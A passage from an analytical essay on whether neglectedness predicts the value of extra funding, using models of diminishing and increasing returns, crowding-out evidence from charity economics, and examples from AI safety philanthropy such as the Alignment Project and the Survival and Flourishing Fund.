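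The $250,000 did not pay for all of that. It appears to be the grant that Open Philanthropy listed as support for education about global catastrophic risks at Stanford. A copy of the grant description on Longterm Wiki mentions student research and a speaker series, but not training AI researchers. Open Philanthropy gave MATS about $1.0m for its second cohort, another $2.0m for its third, and $2.6m in a later pair of grants. Those sums total almost 23 times the original grant, and the programme had other funding. These figures don't show whether the hundredth fellow cost less than the fifth or did more good.

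Berger says that many of the funder's most important grantees did not look important at first. This is a good reason to make speculative grants, but it also means that people pick out the successes afterwards. Suppose a funder makes twenty grants of $250,000, and one leads to 100 units of good while the rest lead to none. Counting only the successful grant gives 100 units for $250,000, twenty times the return on the full $5m. A fair test would examine how all the similar grants made in 2019 turned out, and how many MATS fellows would have entered the field without the programme. The programme's admission rate of 4–7% suggests that many fellows were already strong candidates.

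In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger uses MATS to support the claim that the first dollars in a truly neglected field can go especially far, which sounds like the opposite of increasing returns. He also reports that early field-building in biosecurity produced some real accomplishments, but that the world still responded badly to COVID-19.

The two readings differ over who gets the credit. If early donors get credit for everything that later donors could do because of them, early money looks very valuable. If each dollar gets credit only for what it achieved directly, later money looks better. Crediting both with the same benefit would count it twice. On the curve above, the value of extra money depends only on the total the field eventually reaches, which neglectedness today may predict poorly. If others will bring a $10m field to $58m regardless, an extra million today is worth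 0.0065, more than three times what the field's current size suggests. If they will bring it to $200m, the extra million is worth 0.0016.

### Not knowing where the steep part lies

Defenders of the 1/R rule can keep it even if every field's returns are S-shaped, because donors seldom know K. A donor who thinks the steep part might come at $5m or at $5bn should average over all the possible curves, and the average can show diminishing returns at almost every level of funding. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales within a problem area, but doubts even this because early work also yields information.

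The reply can be put in numbers. Suppose K lies between a minimum a and a maximum b, with every doubling equally likely. The expected marginal value is then

[R/(R² + a²) − R/(R² + b²)] / ln(b/a)

When a is far below R and b is far above it, this is approximately 1/(R × ln(b/a)), the result for a single problem of unknown difficulty.

| What the donor believes about K | Marginal value at $10m | Marginal value at $200m | Ratio |
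|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $100m | 0.0020 | 0.0016 | 1.2 |
| $50m to $200m | 0.0026 | 0.0016 | 1.6 |
| $10m to $1bn | 0.0109 | 0.0010 | 10 |
| $1m to $10bn | 0.0107 | 0.0005 | 20 |
| $50m to $5bn | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | 0.8 |

When the uncertainty spans four orders of magnitude, the ratio is 20 to the nearest whole number, as the rule predicts. Someone who knows almost nothing about two fields is therefore right to prefer the smaller one, even if both have S-shaped returns.

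The last row shows where the reply stops working. Its range is as wide, in proportion, as the range from $10m to $1bn, but it starts at $50m, and the larger field is slightly better. The reply depends on whether the steep part could plausibly lie at or below the field's present size. People often know more about the bottom of the range than the top. An advocate for baitfish may have no idea what success would cost, but still be confident that it would take more than one beginner's salary. When a field has no trained staff or working methods, the cost of developing them sets a minimum, however uncertain the rest of the range is.

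### Finding a field's position

The most direct evidence would be the good done per dollar at several sizes of the same field. While this average is rising, the next dollar does more good than the average dollar. Once the average starts to fall, the field's elasticity has dropped below 1. Marginal value can start falling while the average is still rising. In the worked example, marginal value peaks at $58m, but the average keeps rising until $100m.

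Nobody can measure the share of AI risk that a field has removed, so researchers would need to measure a proxy. A training programme could compare applicants it only just accepted with those it only just rejected, and count how many extra people are doing useful research five years later. If one cohort cost $1m and added four researchers, and a later one cost $2m and added twelve, the cost per added researcher would have fallen from $250,000 to about $167,000. The second $1m of annual spending would have added eight researchers, twice as many as the first. Expert judges who did not know which cohort a researcher came from could check whether the quality of the research had held up.

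Even a result like that could come from a change outside the field. Berger reports that better AI systems made practical safety research more tractable in early 2025, which would have raised the return on every dollar regardless of the field's size. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare small and large subfields in the same year to see whether those that gained mentors or shared tools improved more than those that did not. Funders already have much of the data needed, including records of failed grants and rejected proposals.

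## Why a crowded area can still be the best place to add effort

An area with little funding may have a long record of ideas that people considered and rejected, or nobody may ever have looked at it. A newcomer can't tell which from the size of the budget, so a small budget is hard to interpret even if every field has diminishing returns from the first dollar.

### What other funders may know

Suppose two causes have logarithmic returns, so that R units of money do w × ln(R) units of good and the next unit does w/R. The weight w, which combines importance and tractability, is 10 for the first cause and 1 for the second. Other funders have 11 units to spend. If they split the money evenly, the next unit would do 1.8 units of good in the first cause and 0.18 in the second. Funders who know the weights and want to do the most good therefore move money to the first cause until it has 10 units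 and the second has 1, because the next unit then does 1 unit of good in either.

The second cause has a tenth of the money, yet a newcomer would do no more good there than in the first. Informed funders would leave a third cause empty if even its first unit of funding would do only 0.5 units of good. That cause would be the most neglected of the three and also the worst place for the next unit.

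A newcomer who knew the weights would not go wrong here. The trouble comes from merit that other funders can see and the newcomer cannot:

marginal impact = (p + u)/R

Here p is the merit the newcomer perceives in a cause and u is the merit the newcomer has missed, which is negative if the newcomer overestimates the cause. If the newcomer thinks both causes have a weight of 5.5, the next unit of effort seems to have a value of 0.55 in the larger cause and 5.5 in the smaller. In fact, u is +4.5 for the larger cause and −4.5 for the smaller, so the next unit has a value of 1 in both.

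Defenders can reply that the rule was only meant for causes of similar importance and tractability, but a newcomer can only compare causes that look similar, which means holding p equal. If other funders choose at random or have unrelated goals, u averages zero and the rule applies in full. If they respond to u, a large budget is a sign of merit, which partly offsets the effect of dividing by R.

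The size of the offset depends on how closely funding follows merit. Suppose that, among causes that look alike to the newcomer, expected merit is proportional to R^c, where R is the funding a cause already has. Expected marginal value is then proportional to R^(c − 1).

| c | Expected merit at $100m, relative to $10m | Value of the next dollar at $10m, relative to $100m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
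| 0.25 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 18 | 0.56 |

If funding equals merit multiplied by an unrelated random factor, and both are lognormal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), c is the share of the variance in log funding that comes from merit. When half of that variance comes from merit, the smaller field's tenfold advantage shrinks to about 3.2-fold.

The crowded cause can be better, as in the last row, even when only half the money is given without regard to the causes' weights. In the example with weights 10 and 1, if funders who always divide their money equally hold half of the 11 units, they give each cause 2.75. The informed funders can't take money out of the weaker cause, so the best they can do is put all of their 5.5 into the stronger one. The totals are then 8.25 and 2.75, and the next unit is worth 1.21 in the crowded cause and 0.36 in the neglected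 one.

Low funding may mean only that nobody has checked a cause, or that somebody checked five years ago on evidence that is now out of date. An analyst who spots an underpriced share can profit by buying it, which pushes the price towards its proper level, but a donor who spots an underrated cause earns nothing, and few people are looking. Evaluators who publish the ideas they rejected help newcomers tell rejected causes from unexamined ones. Neglect is also less worrying when it comes from a difference in values, the case that 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) analysed.

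*Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising the 80,000 Hours framework, argues that the roughly $8bn a year the US government spent directly on climate change shouldn't count as a reason against working on it. It says an entrepreneur would hardly see a large injection of cash into an industry as a reason to stay out, though entrepreneurs do avoid markets where strong rivals already serve every customer. In the comments, the author added that if people are rational enough to pick the best problems within a cause, they should also tend to pick the best causes, which would make crowding evidence in a cause's favour. Another commenter replied that people choose more rationally within causes than between them.

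If that reply is right, c is low when a donor compares AI safety with global health and higher when the donor compares two subfields that the same grantmakers review every year. Neglectedness would then be a better guide for choosing between broad areas than for choosing within one.

### Gaps inside crowded areas

A field's budget is also a poor guide to the value of its individual projects, which can differ enormously. Toby Ord reviewed World Bank data on about 100 health interventions in developing countries. Benjamin Todd's *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) reports that the best were about 50 times as cost-effective as the median and 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. Todd settled on a smaller figure for general use, estimating that the best interventions in an area are about 10 times as effective as the mean, and perhaps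 as much as 100 times.

Some evidence suggests less variation. *Effectiveness*, a blog post, quotes a conference report of a talk in which Eva Vivalt showed that the estimated effects of programmes were close to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which has few extreme values. But two programmes that help each participant equally can differ tenfold in cost, so effects per dollar may vary more than effects do. On the other hand, errors in the estimates make the spread look larger than it is, and the project with the highest estimate is often one that its evaluators overrated.

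Suppose the average project in an empty area does 10 units of good per $100,000, and the average in a crowded area does 1. The crowded area has 100 possible projects, two of which do 20. If other funders have paid for 50 projects without regard to quality, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two best is still open. If they have paid for 90, the chance is 19%. If they could tell which projects were best, they would already have funded both. As a commenter on *Against neglectedness* noted, crowding reduces the chance of finding one of the best projects unfunded even when earlier funders chose blindly. This holds only if the newcomer can recognise the best project left.

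This comparison is a little unfair to the empty area, because it compares the crowded area's best projects with the empty area's average. If projects in the empty area vary as much, the best one achieves twenty times the average, or 200 units, and is still available. A crowded area is the better choice when a donor can find its best remaining projects but not the empty area's best ones. That is plausible, because crowded areas have trials, track records and specialists to consult. GiveWell could compare health charities because researchers had already spent decades testing treatments.

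In March 2025, Trevor Levin, who writes about AI policy, called the concept of neglectedness "a disaster for EA" in *tlevin's Quick takes*, though he admitted that this was hyperbole. He often heard people dismiss a project as "not neglected" without checking whether they could improve on what others were doing. He suggested that they multiply importance by tractability at the current margin and drop neglectedness as a separate factor. The world spends over $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy's science programme had supported Nobel Prize-winning work on protein design. In US politics, which is also crowded, effective altruists had started or funded polling and message-testing that outcompeted established organisations.

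Michael Dickens replied that he could not think of a good intervention that wasn't neglected. He thought "scientific research" was too broad a category, and compared it to calling shrimp welfare crowded because animal shelters get money. He added that if Levin meant polling about AI safety, nobody had been doing it. Levin agreed that AI safety polling had been highly neglected, but said he had meant election campaigns, which he considers a badly optimised field with many easy improvements left. Karthik Tadepalli argued that every neglected field is part of some larger field that isn't neglected, so good grants inside crowded fields are no evidence against the rule. If many think tanks had been planning AI safety polls, with funders ready to pay, the polls would have happened anyway and another donor would have achieved little.

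Tadepalli's reply works for AI safety polling, where the work was missing and anyone could have confirmed this by counting. It works less well for election campaigns, where plenty of people already test messages and run polls but, Levin complains, do it poorly. A defender could count only the good work, but then neglectedness depends on a judgement of quality rather than a simple count of resources, and that judgement is most of what a donor needed in the first place.

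Benjamin Tereick said that the number of people working on a problem helps to answer whether someone else will solve it, and Levin conceded that this seemed quite relevant. For a specific project, a donor can often find out whether someone else will do it by asking the organisations most likely to.

A gap may also exist for a good reason. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023) proposes measuring neglectedness for solutions instead of problems. Its best example is nuclear war. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to preventing it, and only a small fraction to finding ways to grow food without sunlight afterwards. But outsiders can easily see gaps that aren't there. In the comments, a biotechnologist described interviewing at a company that builds sensors from aptamers, molecules that bind to chosen targets. The company had almost no competitors in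 aptamer sensors but many in testing, because customers could buy other kinds of test. The post also listed rainforest preservation as a neglected answer to climate change, and another commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy has more money.

Almost anything is neglected compared with something else. Clean energy looks short of money compared with university education, but well funded compared with farmed animal welfare. Commenters on the same post disagreed about whether global poverty is neglected. One pointed out that official aid is nearly $200bn a year. Another replied that much of it serves political goals and is tiny compared with a world economy of over $100 trillion. A donor choosing between two specific grants can ignore this dispute, because the useful comparison is with whatever the money would otherwise fund.

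The amount of work left also matters, and a large, well-funded problem can have far more of it than a small one with less funding. If the large problem has 1,000 worthwhile projects and funders have paid for 100, 90% are still open. If the small one has 20 and funders have paid for 15, only 25% are still open.

Some people would rather add effort to a crowded cause because it is already succeeding. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) makes this case for mainstream social movements, where change is under way and more support could speed it up. That is possible, but such a movement may also succeed without the extra help.

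### Problems whose value comes at the end

*Against neglectedness* makes a separate argument about what it calls clustered value problems, where progress does little good until everything is in place. Its examples include wiping out an infectious disease, and designing "friendly" AI if any error in the design could still lead to disaster. Because someone has to do the hard final part, every hour a solution requires is worth the same, and diminishing returns are largely irrelevant.

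The argument is right that solving the easy parts first brings no early benefit. But the total work required is usually unknown, and in Cotton-Barratt's model expected returns diminish when it is unknown, even though anything short of a solution is worthless. The essay's conclusion therefore holds only if someone knows roughly how much work the solution takes.

Suppose solving a problem by some deadline takes 1,000 person-years of work. If other people will supply between 500 and 1,500, with every total in that range equally likely, one more person-year raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. If they will supply only between 50 and 150, an extra person-year adds nothing because the total will still fall far short, so the more crowded problem is clearly the better choice. An extra person-year also adds nothing if others will supply at least 2,000, because they will solve the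 problem anyway. An extra worker should therefore look for a problem that others will bring close to a solution but may not solve.

Without a deadline, the neglectedness rule holds again. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a year, and eradicating it will take another 1,000 person-years of work. If 100 people are working on it, an extra person-year brings eradication forward by a hundredth of a year and saves 10 lives. If only 10 people are, it brings eradication forward by a tenth of a year and saves 100. The extra person-year saves ten times as many lives on the smaller team, as the rule predicts, although this assumes that 10 people keep working for a century.

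Estimates based on past results can miss cases where added effort achieves more than earlier effort did. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) imagine a farmer who needs to clear a rock that takes two people to lift. One worker alone can't move it, so if the farmer assumed that a second would do no better, she would never hire anyone. Côté and Steuwer think charity evaluators make a similar mistake when they predict the return on the next dollar from the return on the last. Their real-world example is footbinding in China, which lasted for a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up.

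Côté and Steuwer suggest the Shapley value, which averages each person's contribution over every possible order of arrival. If lifting a rock takes two workers, each gets credit for half a rock. Côté and Steuwer admit that this method requires far more information than anyone has about aid programmes. The Shapley value also doesn't measure what a single newcomer would add, which is a whole lifted rock if the other worker is coming and nothing if not.

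### Whether people neglected AI risk for bad reasons

Defenders of the rule answer the informed-funders objection in the case of AI by arguing that people ignored the possibility of an AI catastrophe for reasons unrelated to merit. The risk was unfamiliar, its probability was hard to estimate, and many of the people it threatens have not been born. In the model, this means u is unrelated to R.

Some evidence for this existed before the money arrived. A commenter on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* cited a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe from AI at 5%, while annual spending on AI safety was a few hundred million dollars. If the researchers closest to the technology took the risk that seriously, low spending did not reflect an informed consensus that the problem was small, though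 it could have reflected a belief that nobody knew how to make progress.

Since then, governments have set up institutes to test advanced models, and donors have multiplied their spending, which Manifund expects to more than triple in 2026. This gives the defenders some support, because it suggests that the earlier neglect wasn't the result of funders examining the problem and finding it hopeless. But AI systems also became far more capable over the same years, which made the risk more pressing and safety research easier, so some of the funders who waited may have been right to do so.

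The answer is weaker for choices inside AI safety today. Staff at large funders such as Coefficient Giving compare subfields as part of their job. If they have looked closely at a small subfield and passed it over, a donor who shares their aims should take that as a warning. If they haven't assessed it yet, its small budget is poor evidence of low merit. When budgets triple in a year, marginal values are unlikely to have become equal across subfields, so there should still be good opportunities that nobody has assessed.

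Government funding has to be interpreted differently, because governments also care about national security and economic growth. They can fund one topic heavily and a closely related one very little. In the *tlevin's Quick takes* thread, the forum user calebp gave the example that information security in the US government was not very neglected, but standards for the data centres that train the most advanced models were. A donor who looked only at total funding for "AI security" would have missed this difference.

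The broad comparison between AI and other causes is less affected. A commenter from 80,000 Hours replied to *Against neglectedness* that objections of this kind probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing their order. That comment predates the recent growth in funding. Each further increase in funding makes the ranking depend less on AI safety's small budget and more on how much good its next projects can do.

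### Where the three views part

Take two fields that look equally important and tractable, one receiving $10m a year and the other $100m. Someone who trusts the neglectedness rule expects the next dollar to do about ten times as much in the smaller field. Someone who believes in increasing returns asks whether the smaller field has the trained people and working methods to use the money. Someone persuaded by the informed-funders model expects much less than a tenfold difference until they learn why others stayed away.

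A new donor choosing between a crowded field and a smaller one could settle much of the question by finding out whether earlier funders examined the smaller field, and whether those funders wanted the same things as the donor. The donor would also need to know whether it can recognise good projects that people in the crowded field have missed, and whether the smaller field is short of money or of something else. The hardest question is how much the other funders will give after the donor acts.

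## Whether spending attracts or displaces other people's effort

If a $100,000 gift fills a small charity's budget gap, a foundation may give the charity $70,000 less than it had planned, which economists call crowding out. The gift might instead persuade the foundation to look more closely at the charity and add money of its own, which is called crowding in. Measuring neglectedness by a field's current resources doesn't account for either response.

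### The response as a number

Suppose each dollar from a donor changes what others give to the field by c dollars, with c negative when they withdraw. Count the good done by the donor's own dollar as 1, and let w be the good that a dollar of the others' money does in its alternative use. If everyone's money is equally useful inside the field, then

net value per dollar = 1 + c × (1 − w)

If others withdraw 70 cents for each dollar a donor gives, the field gains only 30 cents. But if they spend the 70 cents on something half as good, that does as much good as 35 cents spent in the field, so the donor's dollar has a net value of 65 cents. If the dollar instead attracts 50 cents that would otherwise have done nothing the donor values, its net value is $1.50. Fundraisers like to quote figures like this last one, but they are too high whenever the extra money comes from other good work.

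| Change in others' giving per dollar (c) | Value of that money in its other use (w) | Net value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| −0.70 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| −0.70 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| −1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| +0.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| +0.50 | 0.8 | 1.10 |
| +0.50 | 1.2 | 0.90 |

Crowding out can be welcome when the displaced money goes somewhere better, and attracting money from better work does harm.

When c is −1, the net value is w. For example, if a large foundation has promised to bring a charity's budget up to $2m whatever anyone else gives, a $100,000 gift to the charity leaves its budget unchanged and frees $100,000 for the foundation's next-best grant. The donor has in effect funded that grant instead, so the neglectedness of the charity's own field doesn't affect the value of the gift.

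The formula gives the neglectedness rule some support, because a gift to an empty field can crowd out effort (negative c) only if it deters someone who was about to enter. If the net value is 1.5 in a small field and 0.65 in one ten times larger, the small field's tenfold advantage grows to about 23-fold. If the two values are swapped, it shrinks to about 4.3-fold. Responses of this size could reverse a twofold difference between fields, but not a tenfold one.

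### What economists have measured

Researchers can't estimate c just by checking whether grants and donations rise together. As *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* points out, a natural disaster makes both the government and private donors want to give more to the Red Cross. Grants and donations then rise together even if neither affects the other, which makes crowding in look more common than it is.

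Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, tried to remove this bias using tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 American charities, most of which provided social services, housing or food. To isolate changes in government grants that were unrelated to local need, they used changes in the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which affects how much grant money the state's charities receive. A plain regression showed donations rising by 2.5 cents for each dollar of grants, but the corrected estimate showed them falling by about 76 cents.

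Most of this fall came from charities cutting their own fundraising. They spent about 14 cents less on it for each dollar of grants, and each dollar of fundraising had been bringing in about $5.64. The cut therefore cost them around 80 cents in donations per dollar of grants, slightly more than the whole fall, which implies that donors who were still being asked gave a little more than before. A $1,000 grant reduced donations by $757 and saved $141 in fundraising costs, leaving about $384 more for services. Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could limit the loss by requiring charities to match part of a grant with new donations. A private funder could similarly ask a grantee to keep raising money elsewhere.

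The 76-cent estimate has a standard error of about 30 cents, so the data are consistent with anything from roughly 18 cents to $1.34. Leaving out charities concerned with crime and the law lowers the estimate to 55 cents, while adding environmental charities raises it to $1.26. Greater seniority among representatives also predicted less grant money for charities, which is surprising. The study excluded charities that never reported any fundraising, so its result may not apply to a young organisation that has no fundraising to cut.

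It also measures the loss to one charity, which can be much larger than the loss to its field. Some of the missing donations probably went to other charities, but Andreoni and Payne knew of no estimate of how much. If a grant leads one AI safety group to stop approaching donors, and those donors fund a similar group instead, c is strongly negative for the first group but close to zero for AI safety.

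Reviews of the wider literature find no consistent effect. *Government support and charitable donations*, a meta-analysis, found that about two-thirds of earlier estimates showed a negative correlation between the two. *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations* combined 637 estimates from 60 studies and found almost no correlation on average, though the estimates varied partly with whether a study had corrected for the kind of bias in the Red Cross example. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* concludes that there is little evidence of crowding out. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, compares four theories of how government money affects donations and finds that none adequately explains the mixed results. A donor therefore has little reason either to apply the 76-cent figure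 to AI safety or to assume that c is zero.

Research spending can attract more spending by others, because one laboratory's results may make another's work more productive. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied industries across OECD countries and firms in France. They used predicted changes in defence research budgets to isolate shifts in public funding that did not come from an industry's own prospects. They found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led to about 5% more privately funded research.

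Converting that percentage into c requires knowing how much public and private money the industry already receives. If an industry has $100m of public research money and $400m of private, a 10% public increase costs $10m and attracts $20m, so c is 2. If the public money is $400m and the private $100m, the same percentages mean that $40m attracts only $5m, and c is about 0.13. Each public dollar attracts the most private money where companies already spend heavily. For AI safety, that would favour research topics that companies care about, but companies might have paid for those anyway.

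### Money that arrives together in AI safety

The Red Cross problem also arises in AI safety. As AI systems become more capable, many donors grow worried at once and give more, whether or not they influence one another.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research around the world. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project began with over £15m and backing from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public agencies in Britain and Canada, among others. OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several smaller funders joined later. The total grew to £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI.

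Later partners added £12m, or 80p for each early pound, but the announcement shows only who joined and when, not whether the early money attracted them. If all £12m came because of the early money, and would otherwise have done nothing for alignment, each early pound was worth £1.80. If only OpenAI's £5.6m was new, and the rest would have gone to equally good alignment work anyway, each was worth about £1.37. If OpenAI had also already decided to spend its share on outside alignment research, the early money attracted nothing of extra value. Telling these possibilities apart would require evidence of what the later partners had planned to do with the money.

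FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, is harder to interpret because even the order of events is unclear. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund as its principal supporters in 2025. FAR.AI calls the money a vote of confidence in its research. One funder's careful assessment may well have reassured the others, but they could also have decided independently. Since several of these funders already support AI safety, much of the money would probably have gone to similar work anyway, so w may be close to 1, in which case even a large c adds little.

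The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offers a better comparison because it published its totals before and after a second donor arrived. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds its grant rounds. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, joined him in 2026. Manifund reports that SFF recommended $34.33m in 2025. In its main 2026 round, SFF recommended $63.13m, with $34.10m from Tallinn and $29.03m from Moskovitz.

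Moskovitz's effect on Tallinn's giving is the difference between what Tallinn gave in 2026 and what he would have given on his own. Tallinn's contribution was almost the same as the previous year's total, which is some evidence that Moskovitz didn't displace him. If Tallinn would have given $50m on his own, because the risks had come to seem more urgent, each dollar from Moskovitz reduced Tallinn's giving by about 55 cents. If he would have given $28m, each dollar attracted about 21 cents more from him. The published totals are consistent with either figure. A private budget that Tallinn wrote before Moskovitz joined would be much better evidence.

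Moskovitz might otherwise have given the $29m through Coefficient Giving instead of SFF, in which case AI safety gained little extra money. Coefficient's planned spending on catastrophic risks shows no cut that year, but it was rising so steeply that a cut would be hard to see. The money may still have done more good through SFF if SFF's recommenders found projects that Coefficient would have missed.

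### Matching and conditional offers

A matching offer seems to solve the problem, because the donor states in advance how their giving will depend on other people's. Tallinn has made such an offer for a prize that SFF announced to reward frontier AI companies for starting to inspect one another's security. He will give at least $5m, plus one dollar for every two that other funders give, up to another $5m. The prize will therefore be worth at least $5m, and will reach its maximum of $20m if other funders give $10m.

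Each dollar from another funder appears to attract 50 cents of Tallinn's matching money (c = 0.5). But Tallinn already gives tens of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, and will probably spend any unused matching money there too. If the unused money would do 90% as much good as it would have done as a match, the match raises the value of the other funder's dollar from 1 to only 1.05. Tallinn's $5m of matching money might attract $10m, but only if the other funders would not have given without the offer.

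Tallinn also pledged $10m to Lightcone Commons, a new scheme for distributing grants, on condition that others gave $10m. The tentative list of other funders at its launch adds up to about $14.3m, over $4m more than the condition required, so another dollar would have released none of Tallinn's money. About $2m of the $14.3m came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which was closing and had to spend its remaining money on similar work anyway, so that part was hardly new money for the field.

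A matching condition can't show that anyone else gave because of it. At most, it shows that the donor who set it would have withheld the money if the match had fallen short. Even that is doubtful, since a donor who cares about a project may fund it anyway. Records of what donors did with their money after failed matches would show how often they held to their conditions.

The form of an offer can also affect how donors respond. Clochard, Imai and colleagues reviewed experiments comparing matching with rebates, which return part of a gift to the donor. People respond differently to the two even when both make giving equally cheap, though the difference is smaller outside the laboratory. These experiments concern charitable giving in general, and a foundation with professional staff may pay more attention to the real price.

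### Whether alignment grants relieve companies of costs

Others' money may also be less useful inside the field than the donor's, especially when it belongs to a company that wants a product as well as a safe system. If a dollar of it does v units of good in the field, the formula becomes

net value per dollar = 1 + c × (v − w)

Suppose an AI company needs to test a model for dangerous behaviour before release, and a charity does some of the testing for free. For each dollar the charity spends, the company cuts its own equally good testing by 60 cents and spends the savings on making its next model more powerful. If the donor values a dollar of testing at 1 unit and thinks the company's new spending does no good, the net value of the charity's dollar is 0.4 units. If the donor thinks the new spending does 0.2 units of harm per dollar, the net value falls to 0.28 units.

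Outside work can also oblige a company to spend more. A $50,000 study that exposes a flaw may lead the company to spend $500,000 fixing it, which makes c equal to 10. If the company's own staff would have found the flaw a month later, most of the gain comes from fixing it a month sooner.

How much effort outside alignment work saves companies therefore depends on whether they would have done that work themselves. The projects UK AISI describes differ in this respect. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are developing a way to make AI training more predictable, and will test whether one technical change makes training faster and improves performance. An AI company would have an obvious commercial reason to pay for that. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using economic theory to study how institutions and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A company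 has less reason to pay for research that may help governments regulate it. The training project may still be worth funding if companies are too impatient to try it, but funding it is more likely to displace their own spending.

The public record of company giving is mixed. The AI Safety Fund, which the industry's Frontier Model Forum set up in 2023 with over $10m, has announced no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down, according to Manifund. Philanthropic giving was rising fast at the time and may have displaced company money, but the fund may also have simply spent what it had. In contrast, OpenAI put £5.6m into the Alignment Project, and the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing resources valued at $250m over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. None of this shows what companies spend on their own safety work, where displacement would matter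 most. A company could pay for outside research with money it would otherwise have spent on its own alignment team.

### Whether policy work makes others spend

Policy work can change other people's spending without persuading them to donate. If a law requires AI companies to test their systems, the companies have to pay for the tests, and if a legislature creates an agency to do the testing, taxpayers pay for it.

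Suppose a $2m campaign raises the chance of a testing law by five percentage points, and the law would make companies spend an extra $200m on testing. The expected increase is $10m, so c is 5. If each dollar spent on testing does 0.3 units of good and would otherwise have done none, the companies' response is worth 1.5 units per campaign dollar. But companies might take half the money from voluntary safety research that does 0.6 units per dollar. Losing $100m of that research would reduce the expected gain to zero. Opponents who spend money to defeat the bill would lower the value further.

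The size of c also depends on what companies would have spent without a law. If they would have spent $100m of the $200m anyway, the campaign caused only half the increase. A law that requires what companies already do may add little spending at first, though it could stop them from cutting back later.

Policy advocacy may lead to government spending on technical research. A government institute runs the Alignment Project, which pays for technical research, and has brought in money from AI companies. Policy advocates who helped to create the institute could reasonably claim part of the credit for those grants, but they would need evidence that ministers would not have created it without them, not just that their advocacy came first.

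### Evidence that would settle the sign

The Alignment Project's unfunded finalists are a useful comparison group for testing whether alignment grants displace other funding. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications and funded 60, leaving 41 that passed the first assessment but that it did not fund. If half of the 41 found money elsewhere within a year, many of the funded projects would probably have found it too, and the programme's grants partly displaced other funders. If almost none did, displacement was probably small. It would be best to compare proposals just above and just below the cut-off, because the strongest applicants could have raised money most easily.

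The decline of the Long-Term Future Fund could show how other funders respond when one spends less. Until 2024 it made 100–200 grants a year, worth around $5–6m in total, but its public database lists only 20 grants worth $1.2m for 2025. Its managers attributed its closure in 2026 partly to institutional friction over certain kinds of grant. Like the changes in congressional seniority that Andreoni and Payne used, the fall in funding had little to do with the quality of the work. If other funders supported the applicants it would have funded, its earlier grants had probably been displacing other money. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made over 1,200 mostly small grants in 2026, and some may have gone to the same kinds of people. But BlueDot may have planned these grants regardless of the fund's decline, so researchers would need to trace individual applicants.

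Studying how company spending responds requires different data. Researchers could track staff numbers and computing budgets for several safety topics within the same companies, and see how they change when outside funding for one topic suddenly rises. If companies move people off that topic while keeping them on the others, c is negative. If they hire more people to build on the outside results, c is positive. Companies could report these numbers confidentially to an independent researcher.

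Many AI laws apply only to developers above a certain size, so researchers could study the effect of policy by comparing companies just above and just below the limit, before and after a law takes effect. They would need to count voluntary safety research separately from compliance, because total spending could rise even if voluntary research, the more useful kind, fell.

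## Scarce inputs that money does not quickly buy

A grant that does not displace other funding can still achieve little if the field is short of something besides money. Suppose a field has 100 able researchers, and each costs $300,000 a year in salary, equipment and overheads, for a total of $30m. If donors offer $40m a year, the last $10m goes unspent until more researchers join the field.

Economists call two inputs complementary when more of one raises the value of the other. In the extreme case, money and people combine in fixed proportions:

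output = min(money/a, people/b)

Here a and b are the money and the people that one unit of output requires, and min means the smaller of the two. If a unit of output is one year of research, a is $300,000 and b is 1. With 100 researchers, $20m produces 67 units, while $30m and $60m both produce 100. At $60m, people are the bottleneck (the input whose shortage limits output), so another researcher adds a full unit and another dollar adds nothing. At $20m, another researcher adds nothing because there is no money to pay them.

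The size of a field's budget doesn't show whether the field is short of money or short of researchers. A field with $10m and 20 researchers can use only $6m, while one with $100m and 500 researchers could use $150m. The neglectedness rule implies that the next dollar does ten times as much good in the smaller field, but it actually does none there because the field already has more money than it can use.

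Fixed proportions are too strict for most work, because money can partly make up for missing people by giving the existing ones assistants or faster computers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. It is zero for fixed proportions and rises as replacement gets easier. A standard formula is

output = (½m^r + ½p^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where p is the number of researchers and m is the budget divided by $300,000. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(m × p). With 100 researchers it gives these outputs:

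| Budget | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $60m | 100 | 133 | 141 | 146 |
| $120m | 100 | 160 | 200 | 225 |

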